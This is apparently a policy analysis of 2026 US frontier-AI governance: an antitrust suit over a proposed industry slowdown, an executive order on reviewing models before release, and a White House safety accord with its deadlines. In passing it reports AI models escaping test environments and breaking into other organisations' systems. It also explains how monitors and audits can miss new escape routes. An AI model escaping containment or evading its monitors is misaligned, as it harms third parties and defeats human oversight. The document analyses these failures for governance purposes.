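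Harm is also difficult to prove. No subscriber could have received a noticeably worse product in the six days between the essay and the suit, and the plaintiffs would have to show how good a model would have been without any agreement. The companies also have a constitutional right to ask the government for new rules, even ones that would reduce competition, so the parts of the essay that call for government action are probably protected.

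Even a weak case can influence what companies do, because successful antitrust plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year, the total loss would be $240 million and the damages $720 million. A company lawyer who does that calculation will probably advise staff to say less to people at other laboratories. Transcripts and internal emails could also become public if the case proceeds far enough. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a ruling.

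### The request for an exemption

Companies still approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors. The request was apparently broader than the waiver in Amodei's essay, which covered certain safety conversations.

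If an antitrust exemption let the four largest developers agree to slow down, customers would have more reason to worry about a cartel, in which the leaders stop competing with one another, than about "moat-digging". A smaller company outside the agreement could carry on and catch up. The exemption would help keep such companies out if the leaders also wrote expensive standards and persuaded the government to impose them on everybody.

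A much narrower exemption was already before Congress in September. Kitson reports that a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, part of a defence bill, would protect companies that share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged similar information since 2025. The proposal would not cover an agreement about the speed of AI development.

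Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted in November opposed a formal exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes one who warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Many did want guidance from the antitrust agencies, though one wished for more confidence in how today's agencies would perform. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep people safe. The paper is useful for its arguments, but it is a poor measure of expert opinion because it doesn't name the experts or give exact numbers.

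Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, writes that the existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. American law has several that could apply:

| Route | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Companies describe a plan and the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge it | Does not stop customers from suing |
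| Standards body | An open organisation writes safety tests that any developer can use | Members may not use it as cover for an agreement on output |
| Registered joint research | Companies notify the government of a research venture, which limits damages to actual losses instead of triple | Does not cover agreements about selling products |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The government sponsors and supervises an agreement, and companies that follow it gain a defence in court | Needs the administration's support |
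| Ordinary regulation | Congress sets a limit and each company obeys it | Needs a new law |

The first three routes would suit shared tests and research better than a limit on the pace of development. The Defense Production Act might cover an agreement to slow development, but an administration that dismissed the exemption as a way for companies to shield themselves from competition seems unlikely to sponsor one. Regulation is the cleanest solution, because companies that obey the same law do not have to agree with one another.

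### The sceptics and the companies' answers

Within hours of the essay's publication, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing themselves immediately, without help from Washington. If they refused, he wrote, everyone would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Sacks was also promoting the argument that a slowdown would let China catch up, so he was daring the companies to do something he considered harmful.

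The dare does identify what the September promises lacked. Nothing in antitrust law prevents Anthropic from delaying its own next model. But failing to meet the dare would not prove Sacks's conclusion, because a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to slow down alone if that means losing its business to less careful rivals. If the companies had met the dare together, they would have strengthened the consumers' case.

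In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that an unregulated race is dangerous but does not want him to set its pace. Karpf's main reason is that Anthropic was winning. It was preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A shared slowdown can help a leader even when the leader's concern is genuine. If a rival is three months behind and everyone drops to half speed, the rival needs six months to reach the leader's current position, so the leader has twice as long to sell the better product.

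Hanley and Rao (2026) responded more harshly to the exemption in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling it "a ruse". They offer a way to structure safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership. The existing legal routes support them on one point, since most cooperation on safety does not need an exemption. They are less persuasive if they mean that the companies had no real legal problem, because an agreement on speed is the kind that antitrust lawyers worry about, and the suit preceded their article.

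Companies answered the charge of capture partly by asking for rules that would bind them. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a long text in favour of mandatory national safety requirements days before the essay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had long supported regulation even when this led people to accuse it of capture. A company seeking capture would also ask for regulation, preferably of a kind it could afford more easily than its rivals, so the content of the rules is better evidence than the companies' support for regulation.

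On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, accept tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the frontier and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time.

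A law of this kwould avoid the problem of rivals agreeing on speed, and an evaluator whose access depended on it would be harder to remove. It would also let Congress decide who sets the pace of frontier development, which answers part of Karpf's objection, although a developer would again have written the first draft. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. They could still expect resistance from the White House, which had obtained its own promises from the companies in September.

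## The White House accord of September 2026 and its deadlines

Before it obtained those promises, the Trump administration had planned for the government to examine powerful models itself. Officials worried that attackers could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against critical infrastructure. They had an executive order ready that would have sought access to the most advanced models 90 days before release, but Trump scrapped it on 21 May.

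### The June order

AI companies helped to block the first version of the order and then helped to bring it back. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, they and David Sacks warned that a 90-day review was too long for such a fast-moving industry. That was a reasonable concern, because a company that finishes a new model every three months would have its next one ready by the time it could release the last. But executives at several of the largest developers told officials that models would keep getting more powerful, so the White House could not put off an order forever. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, worked to revive it. Trump signed it on 2 June, once he felt that enough of the industry would accept 30 days. The length of the review therefore depended heavily on what companies would accept,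 and WIRED's account does not mention anyone asking how long a proper test takes.

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by a law firm, describe the process:

1. Government agencies design classified tests of how well a model can hack.
2. The National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
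3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer releases the model to "trusted partners", which it chooses together with the government.
5. The developer releases the model to the public.

PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) described the review as lasting up to a month before public release. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the public may wait longer because the 30 days come before the release to partners. If the partners then had the model for three weeks, the government would have 51 days before the public could use it.

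The order has two larger weaknesses. Developers can decline to take part, and the tests that select models for review measure only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon might never be selected. Defense One reports that the order forbids agencies to require licences for AI products. Taft quotes narrower wording, under which the section only does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Congress could still create such a requirement.

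The agencies had 60 days, until about the beginning of August, to set up the tests. By September the government had a framework for the reviews but had not published it. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking for its release (ARI, 2026). The signatories range from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for less regulation, to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted to know the framework's standards, structure and operating details. They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could put smaller developers at a disadvantage and "enable regulatory capture".

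The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not the rules of the process, such as what officials may do if they find a serious danger on the thirtieth day.

Washington was also considering a new AI regulator. On 4 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would run the body under either model being considered. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, had reportedly telephoned Trump about the proposal.

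### The lunch on 29 September

Trump invited the heads of the technology companies to lunch in the East Room of the White House on 29 September. By then Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Seventeen days before the lunch, Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down.

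Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists who signed for each: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump signed too. Sam Altman was giving a speech at an OpenAI event in Silicon Valley that day.

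Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest companies in the industry, did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were both at the lunch. Both companies had signed the White House pledges of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024, so their decision not to sign does not necessarily mean that they object to safety promises in general.

The White House hosted the meeting, but Zuckerberg, the head of one of the signatories, drafted the text. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a conversation the week before between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who were seated next to each other at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, the Chinese president. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, recounts that Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang and sent around a draft before the lunch, and that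 Huang gathered support among the guests. People familiar with the meeting told Politico that Zuckerberg was the accord's chief architect, though two of them said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

The process took less than ten days. In 2023, more than two months passed between the Biden administration's first meeting with the chief executives and the announcement of the pledges. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* describes those pledges as an agreement that officials negotiated with developers. The person who writes the first draft largely decides which subjects come up. A developer's text isn't necessarily weak, and Zuckerberg chose to include outside audits. But he was not among the four chief executives who had publicly backed slowing down, and the accord does not mention the speed of development. It starts from the principle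 that every company is responsible for its own technology.

### Four layers of control

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits". In 2026, several models being tested on closed networks found a way onto the internet and broke into another firm's computers.

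The first layer is internal controls. The company has to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. It also has to make sure models do not enter other systems in unintended ways. In the example, software could watch the model's network traffic and stop the test when the model contacts an outside computer.

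The second layer is an internal team that checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. The team might stage a fake escape to see whether the alarm goes off. This layer responds to a real failure. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the lunch that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord requires companies to "empower" the team but doesn't specify what powers it should have. If the team can't stop a test, a company could have the second layer in place and still ignore warnings from its staff, as OpenAI reportedly did.

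The third layer is an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are working. The fourth is a committee of independent directors, which receives reports from everyone in the first three layers and makes sure the company deals with what they find. In principle, this gives a worried employee or auditor a way to go past the chief executive. This may be less effective at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes and so can decide who sits on the board.

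The idea is sound, and banks supervise their finances in a similar way. It also fills a gap, because most of the companies' safety frameworks did not mention internal audits in 2025.

But extra layers help only if each one checks something the others have missed. Suppose the monitoring software misses 10% of the routes by which a model could escape, and the internal team finds and closes half of these, leaving 5%. If an auditor then runs new tests and finds half of the rest, the figure falls to 2.5%. If the auditor only reads the team's reports, the figure will probably stay at 5%, because the auditor is likely to miss what the team missed.

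### What the accord leaves out

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that fear of failure would be enough, telling reporters that "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong. In terms of the earlier model of promises, he was relying on *L*, the harm a company suffers when people discover a breach, but he did not explain how anyone would discover one.

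The accord also has no enforcer. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump's answer that the companies are "really going to be policing each other". Nothing in the accord lets one company see another's audits, though rivals have a motive to expose one another's failures. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. Four of them had been facing an antitrust suit for eleven days over an alleged agreement to slow down, but shared safety standards are easier to defend than such an agreement.

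The lack of a standard for auditors may turn out to be the most serious omission. A company chooses its own auditor, who checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company also decides what is intended. If it sets up its monitor to detect only known hacking tools, and the monitor does that, the company passes the audit even if its model can escape by a new method. The Pymetrics audit of 2021 had much the same weakness, because Pymetrics and its auditors had agreed on what to examine.

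Finally, companies do not have to publish anything, including the auditor's name or conclusions. This is hard to reconcile with Johnson's claim at the White House that the signatories would provide "oversight and transparency". An auditor could tell the board in January that the company's controls do not work, and the public might never hear about it.

The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes Trump calling the accord "almost like a constitution". Unlike most constitutions, the accord does not establish who can make or enforce rules.

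### The December deadlines

In October Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It formally adopted its charter in the middle of that month, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December its leaders met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a statement that the White House published that evening:

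| Deadline | What each company promised | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, since a company could rename a team it already has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names one |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement itself |
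| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to get a committee of independent directors together to check that the company is keeping the accord | Whether the company reports a meeting |

These dates make the accord much easier to check. In September a company with no auditor could claim to be looking for one, but from 1 January 2027 a company without one will have missed a deadline. But only the roadmap has to be public, so a journalist checking the other four promises will depend on what the companies choose to disclose.

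The companies promised only to "aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House wording reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company whose committee has not met by then can say that it tried. More importantly, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and not receive the first audit until 2028.

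The order of the deadlines is also slightly odd, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need standards for the controls the auditors will assess. This could be useful if auditors help write the standards, but it could also mean that companies choose an auditor first and then agree with that auditor on what counts as a pass. Each company writes its own minimum standards, so there may be six different minimums.

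The companies agreed to monitor their models in "critical areas", but IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the meeting, notes that nobody has yet fully defined these areas. The auditors' role is also unclear. In September they were to assess a company's controls, but the December statement has them "monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves. That would be a much bigger job, and few organisations can do it. The six companies had four weeks to hire from this small group, so some will probably choose a large consulting or accounting firm that knows how to check procedures but has little experience of testing AI.

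The companies will need to do very different amounts of work to meet the deadlines. OpenAI has had a safety committee on its board since 2024. In October, Anthropic gave evaluators from METR access like that of employees, and it may be able to count them as its outside evaluator. These two companies already do much of what the accord describes. xAI, which released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, has more to change. If SpaceX hires a demanding auditor and lets it examine xAI's models, that would be better evidence of the accord's influence than anything Anthropic does. As of 6 December, the first deadline was more than three weeks away, so nobody could yet say whether any company would meet it.

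### The accord and the pledges of 2023

Five of the six signatories had also signed the White House pledges of 2023, and xAI is the exception. The two sets of promises differ in these ways:

| | Pledges of 2023 | Accord of 2026, with the December dates |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Eight promises, from testing for weapons risks to labelling AI-generated images, many of them loosely worded | Four promises about how a company supervises its own models, to standards the company sets |
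| Deadline | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, but none for the audits |
| Outside check | Outside experts help to test models, and outsiders can earn rewards for reporting weaknesses | An outside auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls |
| Publication | The abilities, limits and safety tests of each major new model | The roadmap for technical controls |

The accord is stronger than the companies' 2023 promises on deadlines and outside checks. In 2023 companies promised to let outsiders look for faults in their models, but not to have outsiders check whether their safety systems worked. The accord is clearly weaker on publication, and it covers less, with nothing on discrimination, privacy, labelling, or theft of model weights.

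The accord should be easier to check than the pledges were. Scoring the pledges took 480 judgements, many of them disputed. Five dated commitments from six companies require only 30, and people are less likely to disagree about whether a company has hired an auditor than about whether it has done enough to "advance privacy". But a company could keep every promise in the accord and still release a model that its auditor considers dangerous, because the accord never requires a company to hold back a model.

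The accord leaves in place the Seoul commitments, in which all six signatories had promised to halt work on a model whose risks they could not contain. But four of the six had since weakened or dropped their own pledges to pause, and they did not restore them in Washington.

### A start, or a substitute for law

Supporters defend the accord mainly as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", not the only thing companies would ever do. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged in the text that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Amodei also called the accord a start, but he seems to have meant something different, since two months later he proposed a law with mandatory audits and limits on the speed of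 development. Sacks was more satisfied and said that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports Johnson's defence, which was that technology had overtaken the proposals in an earlier House report on AI and that consensus among legislators was "elusive". The companies did agree on a text in days, while Congress had been stuck for years. The accord could also bring in outside auditors a year before Illinois begins to require them in January 2028, which is an advantage if the audits happen soon after the auditors are hired.

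The point about technology is weaker. A law that lists specific tests may well go out of date, but a duty to hire an independent auditor does not depend on how any one model works, and Illinois has written such a duty. Johnson's other point, about the lack of consensus, better explains why Congress had not done the same. Trump opposes such legislation, so the White House was partly responsible for the deadlock that made a voluntary agreement look like the fastest option.

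Trump also argued that such complex models are very hard for outsiders to examine. This is at best an exaggeration, since Britain's AI Security Institute has found serious weaknesses in every leading model it has tested. The accord itself also depends on outsiders being able to examine the models.

Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, rejects the whole approach. Pascal told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm from AI was through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers, because the American people suffer the consequences of unsafe decisions. That claim is too strong, since better monitoring might well have stopped some of the escapes of 2026. But Pascal is right about who suffers the consequences, and the accord does not address that problem.

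Suppose a better monitoring system would cost a developer $20 million and prevent a break-in that would cost other companies $50 million and the developer $5 million. The system would save far more than it costs, but a developer that considers only its own losses won't buy it. An auditor under the accord could recommend the purchase, and the board committee could still reasonably decide that it was not in the shareholders' interest. If the victims could recover their losses in court, the developer would stand to lose $55 million and would have a good reason to buy the system.

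According to Duball, OpenAI already faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that the company cannot escape liability on the grounds that its agents acted autonomously. Anthropic warned investors in its share offering documents of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

Such suits could give the accord more force than its text does. If a model causes damage in 2027, the victims' lawyers will want to see what the auditor told the board committee and what the committee did about it. A company that ignored a written warning would be in a worse position than one that never received it. That gives directors a reason to act on what auditors report, but also to ask auditors to put as little as possible in writing.
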